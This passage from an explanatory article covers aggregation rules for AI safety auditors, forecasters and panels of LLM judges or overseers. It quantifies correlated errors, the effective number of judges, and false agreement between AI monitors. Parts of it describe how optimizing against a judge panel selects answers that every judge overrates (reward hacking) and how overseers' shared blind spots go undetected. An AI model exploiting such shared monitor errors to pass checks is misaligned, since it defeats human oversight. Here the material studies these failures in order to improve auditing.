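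Guo and Kong also consider panels with up to k dishonest auditors, who may report whatever does the most damage. As long as k is a small enough share of the panel, the safest rule discards k fails and k passes, then follows one of the remaining auditors at random. If three of five auditors fail a system and one of the five may have taken a bribe, the client removes one fail and one pass, then holds the system back with probability 2/3.

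The best rule also depends on whether the client wants a decision or a probability. Guo and Kong point out that if the client reports a probability and wants to minimize the absolute error, reporting the share of fail verdicts is optimal when all the auditors are honest. Under squared error, the best report is closer to 50%, and the client needs to know the prior and the auditors' reliability to calculate it. For a client who knows neither, the safest report is again 50%.

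### Reproduced failures and clean reports

All of these rules treat passes and fails as the same kind of evidence, but in many audits they differ. If an auditor finds an input that makes a model reveal dangerous instructions, and the client can reproduce the failure, the fault certainly exists. A clean report shows only that one search found nothing. The random-auditor theorem for regret doesn't cover this case because it requires a false-alarm rate of at least 1/n.

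Suppose the prior probability of a fault is 30%, and two auditors each independently have a 50% chance of finding it if it exists. Neither ever finds a fault that isn't there. A calibrated auditor who finds the fault reports 100%. One who finds nothing reports 0.15 ÷ 0.85 = 17.6%, because there is a 15% chance that a fault exists and the auditor misses it, and a 70% chance that there is no fault.

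With both auditors' evidence, the client should be certain if either found the fault. If neither did, the remaining probability is 0.075 ÷ 0.775 = 9.7%. With errors in squared percentage points:

| Estimate | Expected squared error | Improvement on the prior | Approximation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 2,100 | 0 | 0 |
| Random auditor | 1,235 | 865 | 0.61 |
| Average of the two | 981 | 1,119 | 0.79 |
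| Certain if anyone found it, otherwise 9.7% | 677 | 1,423 | 1 |

The average is most wrong when only one auditor finds the fault. It is then 58.8%, although the client has proof that the fault exists.

Majority voting can be even worse, because auditors who found nothing can outvote one who found something. Suppose five auditors each have an independent 20% chance of finding an existing fault. An auditor chosen at random reports it 20% of the time. A majority vote reports it only 5.8% of the time, because at least three auditors must find it, even though at least one does 67.2% of the time.

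Accepting any single finding is safe only if the client can check it. Suppose each auditor finds an existing fault half the time and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound systems. With five independent auditors and a prior probability of 30% that a fault exists, one unchecked alarm and four clean reports lower that probability to 25%. If the client reproduces the failure, the probability is 100% regardless of the clean reports.

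### How much five clean reports are worth

Overlap matters most when nobody finds anything. If p is the prior probability of a fault and m is the probability that every auditor would miss an existing one, then

remaining risk = pm ÷ (pm + 1 − p)

With a prior of 30% and five auditors who each have a 50% chance of finding an existing fault, the remaining risk after five clean reports depends on how much their searches overlap. If the searches are independent, the probability m that all five miss an existing fault is 1/32, and the remaining risk is 1.3%. If the auditors all ran the same search, m is 1/2 and the remaining risk is 17.6%, the same as after one clean report. The five verdicts are identical in both cases, and so is their average, 17.6%.

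Real panels are probably somewhere in between. Suppose no auditor's methods can reveal one fifth of possible faults, and each auditor has a 62.5% chance of finding any of the others. Each still finds half of all faults, but the panel has a shared blind spot:

| Clean reports | Independent searches | One fifth of faults out of reach | Identical searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
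| 2 | 9.7% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 8.1% | 17.6% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 7.9% | 17.6% |

With the blind spot, the risk never falls below 7.9%, and five auditors already bring it close to that. A sixth auditor with the same methods would be nearly useless, while one who could reach the hidden faults would be worth a lot. (The searches can also be better than independent. If two auditors each examine a different half of the system and would certainly find any fault there, two clean reports rule a fault out.)

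A client who assumes the auditors' searches were independent when they were identical would report a risk of 1.3% instead of 17.6%, which is a more dangerous mistake than the reverse. To choose a figure, the client needs to know how much the searches overlapped, and can estimate this by comparing which faults each auditor finds in systems whose faults are already known.

### Harm that needs both a capability and a failed safeguard

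One auditor's finding settles the question only if a single fault is enough to cause harm. In the earlier pathogen example, danger required both a harmful capability and a failed safeguard, each with an independent 50% probability. Averaging the two auditors' overall verdicts in that example had an approximation ratio of only 0.5.

The client can instead ask each auditor whether their own component has the problem. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the product of the two findings is 1 exactly when the model is dangerous, so the approximation ratio is 1. Multiplying also works when the auditors are unsure. If one gives an 80% probability that the capability exists and the other gives a 10% probability that the safeguard fails, the risk is 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%.

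A client who has only the overall verdicts can still get this answer by multiplying them and dividing by the overall prior, which is 25% here. The capability auditor, who knows nothing about the safeguard except that it fails half the time, would report a 40% risk, and the safeguard auditor would report 5%. Averaging these gives 22.5%, but the correct calculation is 0.40 × 0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 8%. This works because each verdict includes the prior probability of the component that the auditor did not test, and dividing by the overall prior removes both of these prior probabilities.

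Pass-or-fail verdicts can lose all the information auditors have. Suppose each problem has a 40% probability instead, and auditors fail a system only if they think it is more likely dangerous than not. An auditor who finds a problem still sees only a 40% chance of danger. Both auditors therefore pass every system, including those with both problems, so no voting rule can help.

De Oliveira and colleagues give a similar example with three possible truths. An action gains 1 under the first and third but loses 0.9 under the second. One source can recognise the first truth and another can recognise the third, but neither can identify the second. Each source therefore always recommends the action, and following their recommendations yields a total of 1.1 over the three cases. Someone who saw both sources' findings could avoid the action in the second case and get a total of 2. De Oliveira and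 colleagues also prove that with only two possible truths, a client who cares about the worst case does as well with recommendations as with findings. That result doesn't cover the capability-and-safeguard case, which has four possible truths because each problem may or may not be present.

Multiplying assumes that the two problems are independent, which may not be true of AI systems. A more capable model might be better at helping users get around its safeguard. Suppose half of all models have the capability, and the safeguard fails in 20% of those and in none of the others. The overall failure rate is then 10%. Multiplying this by the 50% chance that a model has the capability gives a risk of 5%, but the true risk is 10%, because every failure occurs in a model that has the capability. The safeguard auditor should estimate how often the safeguard fails in models that have the capability,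 rather than in all models.

If several auditors check each component, the client can average the estimates for each component and then multiply the averages. Suppose three auditors estimate the probability of the capability at 70%, 80% and 90%, and two estimate the probability of a failed safeguard at 5% and 15%. The averages are 80% and 10%, so the risk is 8%. Averaging all five numbers would give a meaningless 52%, because they estimate two different probabilities.

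### Choosing a rule for each kind of verdict

The right rule depends on what the auditors report and on what else the client knows:

| What the auditors report | Rule | What the client needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the same event | Average them | Nothing more |
| Passes and fails, with errors in both directions | Majority vote | That split votes have usually gone the right way |
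| The same, with no record of past votes | A random auditor, or the best one if their reliability differs | How reliable each auditor is |
| A reproduced failure | Accept it, whatever the others report | That the failure is real |
| Only clean reports | Calculate the remaining risk | The prior, and how likely all the searches were to miss a fault |
| Findings about separate conditions for harm | Multiply their probabilities | How the conditions are related |

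Most audits produce several kinds of result at once. The client should first consider any reproduced failure that is enough to cause harm on its own, because no average or vote should dilute it. The client then has to combine findings about separate conditions to assess the overall risk, and should average only the remaining estimates of the same quantity. To do this, a client would have to ask auditors for the steps to reproduce each failure, a description of what they searched, and a probability for each condition they tested, as well as a pass or fail.

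## Forecasting records, where the outcomes are known

Forecasts of public events give the best test of whether averaging beats trusting one forecaster, because many people answer the same question and the outcome is known within weeks or months. For example, in September 2011 people forecast whether the European Union would make Serbia a candidate for membership within four months, and they later learned that it hadn't. Nobody will ever learn the true probability in the malware workshop.

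Researchers usually grade yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score. This is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

### What averaging gained in a large tournament

The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of people for a four-year series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) studied the tournaments' yes-or-no questions that stayed open for at most 180 days, using forecasts that people with no training in probability made 30 days before the answer was known. Averaging these forecasts lowered the Brier score by about 0.05 compared with a typical individual, who is in effect a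 forecaster picked at random.

In the statistical model, a gain of 0.07 came from less noise, or random error in the forecasts. Averaging lost about 0.02 of this because it pulled the result toward 50% and diluted what some forecasters knew. In groups of 5 to 75 people, extra forecasters improved the average only slightly.

In Neyman and Roughgarden's model, forecasters differ only because they hold different evidence. Real forecasts also differ because of noise, so averaging can help even a panel whose members have all read the same file, though it helps less if they have also talked to each other. Satopää and colleagues found that, in groups of ten, noise reduction mattered less as more members came from the same team, because teammates' forecasts were less noisy to begin with.

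### How often the average wins

The average can have a lower expected squared error than a random forecaster without usually coming closer to the outcome. In *Wisdom of crowds*, Reia and Fontanari (2020) studied the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects predictions of US economic indicators. The data cover 8,650 forecasts with 9 to 87 forecasters each, according to Fontanari (2021). The average beat most of the individuals in less than 70% of these forecasts. In the rest, a client who picked one forecaster at random had at least an even chance of doing as well as the average or better. The identity still holds in those cases, so the forecasters who did worse than the average must have missed by enough to outweigh everyone who did better.

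The average beat every individual in less than 2% of the forecasts. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2023) found a similar rate, 1.5%, in 15,455 forecasting contests from the survey. Beating every individual is a harsh standard, since somebody in a large group will often be close to the answer by luck.

Reia and Fontanari also found that the average tended to be less accurate when the forecasters disagreed more. Wide disagreement guarantees that averaging does much better than picking a forecaster at random, but it can also be a sign that the question is hard.

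### How much extremizing helped

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, analysed the tournament's first year, in which 1,973 people took part. For each of 80 questions with two possible answers, they split the forecasters into a more and a less expert half by the forecasters' own ratings. They averaged each half's probabilities and multiplied the log odds of the result by a factor. (The odds of 70% are 7 to 3, and the log odds are the logarithm of 7/3.) A factor of 2.43, for example, moves 70% to 89%. They then looked for the factor that gave the lowest Brier score on the same questions:

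| Forecasters | Plain average | Best factor | Extremized average |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert half | 0.187 | 2.43 | 0.148 |
| Less expert half | 0.196 | 3.08 | 0.139 |

Extremizing reduced the squared error by 21% and 29%, and the less expert half ended up with the lower error. Baron and colleagues give two reasons why averages are too close to 50%. First, errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. If the right forecast is 90%, a forecast can be at most 10 points too high but up to 90 points too low. Second, sensible forecasters stay closer to 50% because they know they are missing information, some of which other members of the group have. Only the second reason affects the median, and the best extremizing factors for the median were still 1.78 and 2.34.

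The tournament's best performers, called superforecasters, are a harder case because they often worked in teams and shared what they knew. In their 2014 paper on information diversity, Satopää and colleagues used forecasts by 44 superforecasters on 123 events, with 17 to 34 forecasts per event. The plain average scored 0.132, and a method that estimates the overlap from the forecasts themselves scored 0.123 (lower is better). Always forecasting 19%, the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.152, so the average improved on that baseline by 0.020 and the other method by 0.029. Satopää and colleagues note that the average of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing.

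Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, tested several aggregation rules on 899 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best extremizing factors in hindsight were between 1.5 and 1.6. Neyman and Roughgarden's theoretical factor approaches 1.73 for large panels, which is above these but below the factors in the first-year tournament data. Sevilla also reports that the theoretical factor falls within the confidence interval from Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), whose *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* used forecasts from over 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical events.

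The agreement is encouraging but rough, because the theoretical factor multiplies the distance from the prior, while the factors fitted to data mostly multiply log odds and assume a prior of 50%. A factor much larger than 1.73 can also be justified when forecasters share little evidence.

Sevilla also applied the theoretical formula to log odds, giving recent forecasts more weight:

| Rule | Brier score |
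|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 0.122 |
| Average of the log odds | 0.116 |
| The same, extremized by 1.55 (chosen in hindsight) | 0.111 |
| The same, extremized by the theoretical factor from a prior of 50% | 0.111 |
| The same, extremized by the theoretical factor from a prior of 36% | 0.106 |

The theoretical factor did as well as one tuned to the data. A better prior, 36%, then helped as much as extremizing had, but that was the share of these questions that resolved as yes, which nobody knew in advance. Weighting the forecasts to ignore stale ones improved the score more than any factor did. Without that weighting, the plain average of the probabilities scored 0.138. Neyman told Sevilla that the factor should ultimately come from data rather than theory.

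### Why an average inside the range wastes evidence

When two auditors who watched different runs both report 55.6%, the right answer is 60%. But the average, the median and every other rule that stays within the range of the forecasts can only give 55.6%.

Satopää, in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, shows that this problem is general. An aggregate is efficient if it uses all the information in the forecasts. When calibrated forecasters hold different information, an aggregate that lies strictly between the lowest and highest forecast whenever they disagree is never efficient in practice. If there are only finitely many possible forecasts, four steps are enough to prove it:

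1. Take the highest forecast that anyone ever gives, say 90%, and consider all the cases in which forecaster 1 gives it. By calibration, the event happens in 90% of them.
2. An efficient aggregate must therefore also have a mean of 90% over those cases.
3. The aggregate can never exceed 90%, and it is lower whenever another forecaster reports less. Its mean can be 90% only if everybody reports 90% in all of those cases.
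4. The same argument applies to the next highest forecast, and so on down. The aggregate is therefore efficient only if the forecasters never disagree.

In the example of the two watched runs, the model's true violation rate has a mean of 55.6% when the first auditor reports 55.6%. The average of the two verdicts has a mean of only 53.1% in the same cases.

An inefficient average can still be accurate when forecasters share nearly all their evidence, because it undercounts only private evidence. Some rules can avoid this inefficiency by sometimes returning the highest or lowest forecast. For example, if one forecaster knows everything the others know, the efficient rule is to follow that forecaster.

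### Crowds of AI forecasters

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that consulting all three is only slightly more informative than consulting one.

The reported figures imply a larger benefit. One can calculate the score of the three-model average from the models' Brier scores, mean errors and correlations, and it comes to about 0.150. Douven tested 15 models on a first set of 208 questions from a prediction market and found an even larger gain:

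| Study | Random model (expected) | Best model | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro, 3 models | 0.175 | 0.161 | 0.150 (calculated) |
| Douven, 15 models | 0.342 | 0.273 | 0.265 |

In both studies the average beat even the best model but was still far from good. The human crowd on Metaculus did better on the questions in Spiro's study, scoring 0.084. In Douven's study, the average did worse than always answering 50%, and its squared error was about twice that of the market price in August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended.

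Some models' training data probably included the answers to older questions. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, Douven's average had a Brier score of 0.313. Extremizing the average would have worsened that score. If the average's distance from 50% is multiplied by a factor d, the Brier score is a quadratic function of d. It equals 0.25 at d = 0 and 0.313 at d = 1, so its minimum must lie below d = 0.5. The best adjustment was therefore to move the models' average more than halfway back to 50%, whereas the human forecasters' average needed to move away from it. A logistic regression trained on 160 earlier questions scored better, at 0.241, partly by giving nine of the models negative weights.

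Douven cites a study by Schoenegger and others in which the median forecast of 12 AI models was statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from that of a crowd of 925 people. The study covered only 31 questions, so it could have missed a sizeable difference.

The evidence that models' forecasts are more correlated than people's is weaker than it looks. Spiro compares the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but took that range from earlier research instead of measuring it on the same questions. Errors on yes-or-no questions are also correlated just because all the forecasters face the same outcome. If half of all events happen and two calibrated forecasters each score 0.18, their errors have a correlation of 0.61 even when their forecasts are uncorrelated. Some of the gap between models and people may therefore reflect differences in how much they knew rather than in how similar their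 forecasts were.

The strongest evidence of shared error comes from estimation questions with known numerical answers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers to 529 such questions from 15 open models, most of them small, and measured the errors in powers of ten. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. If the model's errors had been as likely to be high as low on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

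They express this as an effective number, meaning how many answers with independent errors would be as accurate as the actual group. For k answers whose errors have correlation ρ,

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Errors in answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty answers were equivalent to 1.10 independent ones. Between different models the correlation was 0.591, which made thirty answers equivalent to 1.65 independent ones and set a limit of 1.7 however many were added. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of identical models, but none of 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than a team made up only of the best model. Three rounds of debate removed 93% of the disagreement within teams but left the shared error almost unchanged.

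The choice of models matters for stronger systems too. In the study by Aitchison and colleagues, mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while bringing in a smaller model they had trained to forecast gained about 2.7. A client can also vary the evidence. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, cites work in which AI agents given different evidence avoided herding and revised their forecasts more substantially than agents given the same evidence.

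### Why audits are harder to learn from

Noise reduction probably carries over to audits, since it needs neither a prior nor a record of outcomes. Extremizing and learned weights are harder to carry over because they have to be fitted to known outcomes. Baron and colleagues fitted their extremizing factors to 80 resolved questions. A panel that audits five systems a year would need 16 years to collect as many outcomes, and the systems and any AI auditors would change during that time.

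Most audit verdicts also can never be checked as clearly as a forecast about Serbia. If auditors report a 5% risk of a disaster and none happens, they may have been right or far too pessimistic. If the developer fixes the faults they found, the outcome no longer tests their verdict. Tournament forecasters learned their scores, and the organisers could use those scores to identify the superforecasters. Auditors of rare harms get no such feedback, and their clients have no equivalent of Metaculus's 36% to use as a prior.

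A client could also ask the auditors some questions whose answers will become known, such as how many violations users will report next month. With enough of those answers, the client could estimate how noisy the auditors are and how strongly their errors are correlated. An auditor who predicts common violations well may still be poor at judging rare disasters, so the client should be cautious about using the same weights for both.

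## Experiments with panels of AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that grades or labels text, for example by deciding whether an answer is correct. Developers often use panels of these judges in place of human graders. Panels are also convenient for research because every member can answer a thousand questions with known answers, which would be impractical with human audit teams.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken all nine. In the main task, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets. One hundred people had already labelled each item, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. People disagreed a lot on a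 third of the items, so the judges probably did worse than they would have on clearer questions.

### How nine judges can be worth two

On the first dataset, MNLI, the judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%, with a mean of 32.5%. If two average judges made their errors independently, both would be wrong on about 10.6% of items. The mean error correlation across all 36 pairs of judges was 0.391, and at that correlation two average judges would both be wrong on about 19% of items.

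Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of judges with a formula that Leslie Kish developed for surveys. (Fortuna and Bertalanič used the same one for their estimation questions.) It comes from comparing two averages:

1. If m judges have independent errors, each with variance v, the error of their average has variance v/m.
2. If k judges have errors with variance v and correlation φ, the error of their average has variance v × (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k.
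3. The two variances are equal when m = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), so this m is the effective number.

For Kohli's panel, this gives an effective number of 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.07 to 2.31. Five judges already had an effective number of 1.96. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/φ, or 2.56 here, so adding a thousand more judges of the same kind would add the equivalent of less than half an independent judge.

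The panel's accuracy fits this figure. Its nine judges were right 72.0% of the time, which is between the accuracy of two and three independent judges who are each right 67.5% of the time. Two such judges, with ties broken at random, would be right 67.5% of the time, and the majority of three would be right at least 75% of the time.

Kohli also simulated judges with the same individual error patterns who erred independently on items of similar difficulty. Their majority would have been right about 94% of the time. The gap shows up at every level of agreement:

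| Vote | Items | Majority correct | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 90.9% | 100.0% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

On the other 111 items, the votes were spread over all three labels. A unanimous panel was right about twice as often as one that split 5–4, so agreement was still informative. But a client who assumed independence would expect a unanimous verdict to be wrong about once in 5,000 items, but it was actually wrong about once in 11.

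A client could also average the votes, using the share of judges who choose a label as its probability. If we measure the squared error of the probability given to the correct label, a single judge scores 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so a random judge's expected error is 0.325. Kohli's error rates and correlation imply about 0.21 for the average of the nine. Averaging removes more than a third of a random judge's expected error, even with an effective number of only 2.18. With independent errors, the figure would have been 0.13. It could not have fallen below 0.105, the square of the mean error rate, however many judges there were. The effective number measures only how much the random variation in errors cancels, so a client can't use it to judge how close the average is to the truth.

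Other panels have produced similar numbers. *SynthAVE* (2026), an e-commerce labelling project, reports that its 21 judge configurations had a mean error correlation of 0.36, which gives an effective number of about 2.6. For 13 judges that gave numerical scores, *RoPoLL* (2026) reports correlations of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third, implying ceilings on the effective number of about 2.0 and 1.4.

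The effective number also depends on what a client wants from the panel. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave 32 judges items from the same three collections. When they scored each vote as right or wrong, as Kohli did, the effective number was between 1.97 and 2.23. They then compared the judges' vote shares with the shares of people who had chosen each label. Measured by squared error, the 32 judges predicted those shares as well as a random sample of 2.3, 3.8 or 3.4 people would, depending on the collection. Adding more judges with the same average errors and correlations would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

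### Against a random judge and the best judge

On MNLI, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a judge picked at random, which is the mean accuracy of the nine judges. The best judge, Qwen3-32B, practically tied with the panel at 71.8%. The panel was less accurate than its best member on the other two datasets and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses. Kohli gives individual error rates only for MNLI, so the panel can't be compared with a random judge elsewhere.

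In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, nearly 10 points more than the 74.6% expected from picking a model at random. The four best models each did better than the vote.

| Study and dataset | Random judge | Majority vote | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
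| Kohli, MNLI | 67.5% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, SNLI | not reported | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, AlphaNLI | not reported | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Kohli, RewardBench | not reported | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Manrique and colleagues | 74.6% | 84.3% | 90.5% |

Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting "does not help" is true only in comparison with the best model. A client who can't tell which model is best gains a lot from the vote. The panel in *SynthAVE* even beat every member, although its effective number of judges was only 2.6.

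Identifying the best judge requires an answer key, and the ranking can change from one dataset to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI by a wide margin, but it came third on MNLI, which uses the same task, with 68.3%. A client who chose it for its SNLI results would have done 3.7 points worse on MNLI than the panel.

Weighting the judges didn't help much either. Weights based on accuracy changed the panel's result by at most 0.2 points on any of Kohli's four datasets. Weights that also accounted for the correlations raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

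*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* compares the rules when judges give scores and the client keeps the highest-scoring answer. A small model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 school maths problems, and five judges scored them. Choosing by the average score yielded a correct solution for 10.0% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the average result of choosing by a single judge's score (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). Using only the judge that had performed best on separate problems yielded 7.5%, but the difference from averaging could be due to chance. None of the more elaborate rules was clearly better than the plain average, and every rule fell far short of the 37% or so of problems that had at least one correct solution among the 32.

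Someone who always knew which judge to believe could do far better than any vote. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, and at least one judge was right on 94.9% of the MNLI items. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that any rule that picks one member's answer is limited by how often all the members fail together, and that the error correlations between pairs don't determine this limit. In the earlier example with three auditors and ten systems, the pairs overlapped equally in both patterns, but all three auditors failed together on two systems in one pattern and on none in the other.

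### What makes judges err together

Kim and colleagues also investigated why models make the same mistakes. On the larger of their two leaderboards, which had 349 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

On that leaderboard, a shared company added 6.6 points to the agreement rate, and a shared base architecture added 7.6. On the other leaderboard, a shared company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement on errors was 13.5 points higher. The errors that better models still make seem to be more alike.

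The Colombian results are consistent with this. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The models with the most similar answers tended to be equally capable rather than from the same company. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Kohli also found that model family mattered little. The mean error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs of judges from the same family and 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges with an effective number of 1.93, lower than the 2.09 of an average group of seven. Family made more difference in *SynthAVE*, where the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. There, a new family also added more than a new prompt.

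Changing the judges' instructions had little effect in Kohli's study. Rewording the question or reversing the order of the labels left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%, which Kohli attributes to shared reasoning amplifying shared errors.

Choosing judges for their differences can make a panel more accurate. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors were strongly correlated with those of two other judges, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members, ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. The new panels were more diverse and 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate. These gains are small, however, and finding them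 required knowing the correct answers.

Missing information can also look like a shared error. Two of the ten hardest Colombian questions depended on a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and another concerned a court ruling too recent for the models' training data. At most one of the 15 models answered each of these three questions correctly. A client could fix these shared blind spots by supplying the documents rather than changing the panel.

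Some of the errors in Kohli's study may not be errors. All nine judges missed 51 of the MNLI items, but 36 of those were in the most ambiguous third, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's supposedly wrong answer. Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared errors, though, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

For comparison, Kohli calculated an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 for groups of ten human labels and concluded that the problem is specific to language models. The comparison favours people because the answer key is the label most of them chose, so a majority of them can't be wrong about an item, while all nine judges can.

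### Why disagreement cannot reveal an error that everyone shares

All these measurements require known answers, which a client usually doesn't have. The client can still measure how often the panel's members disagree, but a panel whose members mostly agree isn't necessarily reliable.

But one set of verdicts isn't enough to justify that trust. The three auditors who reported 20%, 50% and 65% disagreed with each other by the same amount whether the true rate was 40% or 90%.

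More cases don't solve the problem, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves for judges who score many responses. For any set of scores, the true quality of each response could be lower than first thought, by an amount that may vary between responses. If every judge overrates each response by exactly that extra amount, the scores stay the same, and so do the differences between judges, their correlations and every other statistic that uses only the scores.

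Low disagreement can even point to the worse panel. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a part that all five judges share and an independent part of the judge's own:

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the shared error | 100 | 0 |
| Variance of each judge's own error | 25 | 125 |
| Expected squared error of a random judge | 125 | 125 |
| Expected disagreement (mean squared distance from the average) | 20 | 100 |
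| Expected squared error of the average | 105 | 25 |

The last row is the random judge's error minus the disagreement, as the error identity requires. The judges in panel A agree much more closely, but their average has more than four times the error.

Shared errors are more dangerous when someone optimizes against the panel. If a developer generates many versions of a response and keeps the one with the highest average score, the judges' individual errors mostly cancel, but a version that all the judges overrate is more likely to be selected. Trying more versions makes it more likely that at least one will be overrated in this way.

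### False agreement and contradictions

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that some shared errors exist without knowing the right answers. They study two AI overseers that each accept or reject claims. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the two accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors on those claims, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

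The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. A client can therefore reduce false agreement either by finding more accurate overseers or by finding ones whose errors are less correlated. A few calculated cases show how these compare:

| Shares of false claims accepted | Error correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|
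| 20% and 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% and 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% and 25% | 0.26 | 9.5% |
| 15% and 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

Lowering the correlation between the two overseers' errors from 0.36 to 0.26 helps a little, but most of the benefit disappears if the less correlated overseer is also slightly less accurate. Making both overseers more accurate helps more, even if their errors remain just as correlated.

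Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on claims from five datasets. They used the models' yes-or-no answers and two kinds of probe, simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the mean error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a client would learn much more by measuring a particular pair than by checking which companies made the models.

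Reading the models' internal activity instead of their answers reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% with the first kind of probe. The probes shared fewer errors because they made fewer errors overall, not because their errors were more independent. Nearly all of the reduction came from the first term of the formula, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term hardly changed.

The client can detect shared errors without an answer key by writing each claim in two opposite versions, exactly one of which is true. One pair from the study is "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." Each overseer judges the two versions separately. An overseer that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two overseers that each accept both have accepted the same false claim. The client can then count these cases.

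For example, suppose two overseers judge 100 pairs and both accept the false version in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true version. False agreement is 10%, and the contradictions prove that it is at least 6%, a minimum called the consistency floor. In the other 4 pairs, the overseers don't both contradict themselves. If both accept the false version and reject the true one, their answers look the same as a confident, correct agreement.

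An audit client could do something similar by asking AI auditors whether a transcript breaks a rule and, separately, whether it complies. Accepting both claims proves a shared error only if they are worded so that exactly one must be true.

The share of false agreement that the floor accounts for depends on the overseers. When the models answered yes or no, it was 71% to 98%, partly because they were too inclined to answer yes and often accepted both versions of a claim. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this tendency, the share was 30% to 78%. For probes trained on both versions of each claim, it was only 5% to 39% on the three harder datasets. Such training teaches an overseer to be consistent, so its remaining errors are mostly consistent too. A floor near zero therefore does not prove that an overseer is reliable.

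Without an answer key or further assumptions, no higher minimum for shared errors can be proved. There is also no useful maximum, because both overseers could be wrong whenever they accept the same version of a claim, and they typically did so in more than half of the pairs. On the three harder datasets, 8% to 37% of jointly accepted claims were false for the corrected answers, while the provable minimum was only 2% to 11%.

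The probes' confidence can also help a reviewer choose which jointly accepted claims to check. Gorbett and colleagues ranked these claims by how close the less certain of the two probes had been to rejecting them. Among the 10% that came closest to rejection, about 23% were false, compared with about 10% of all jointly accepted claims. A human reviewer with limited time would find more than twice as many shared errors by checking those claims as by checking the same number at random.

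### What evidence from outside the panel can add

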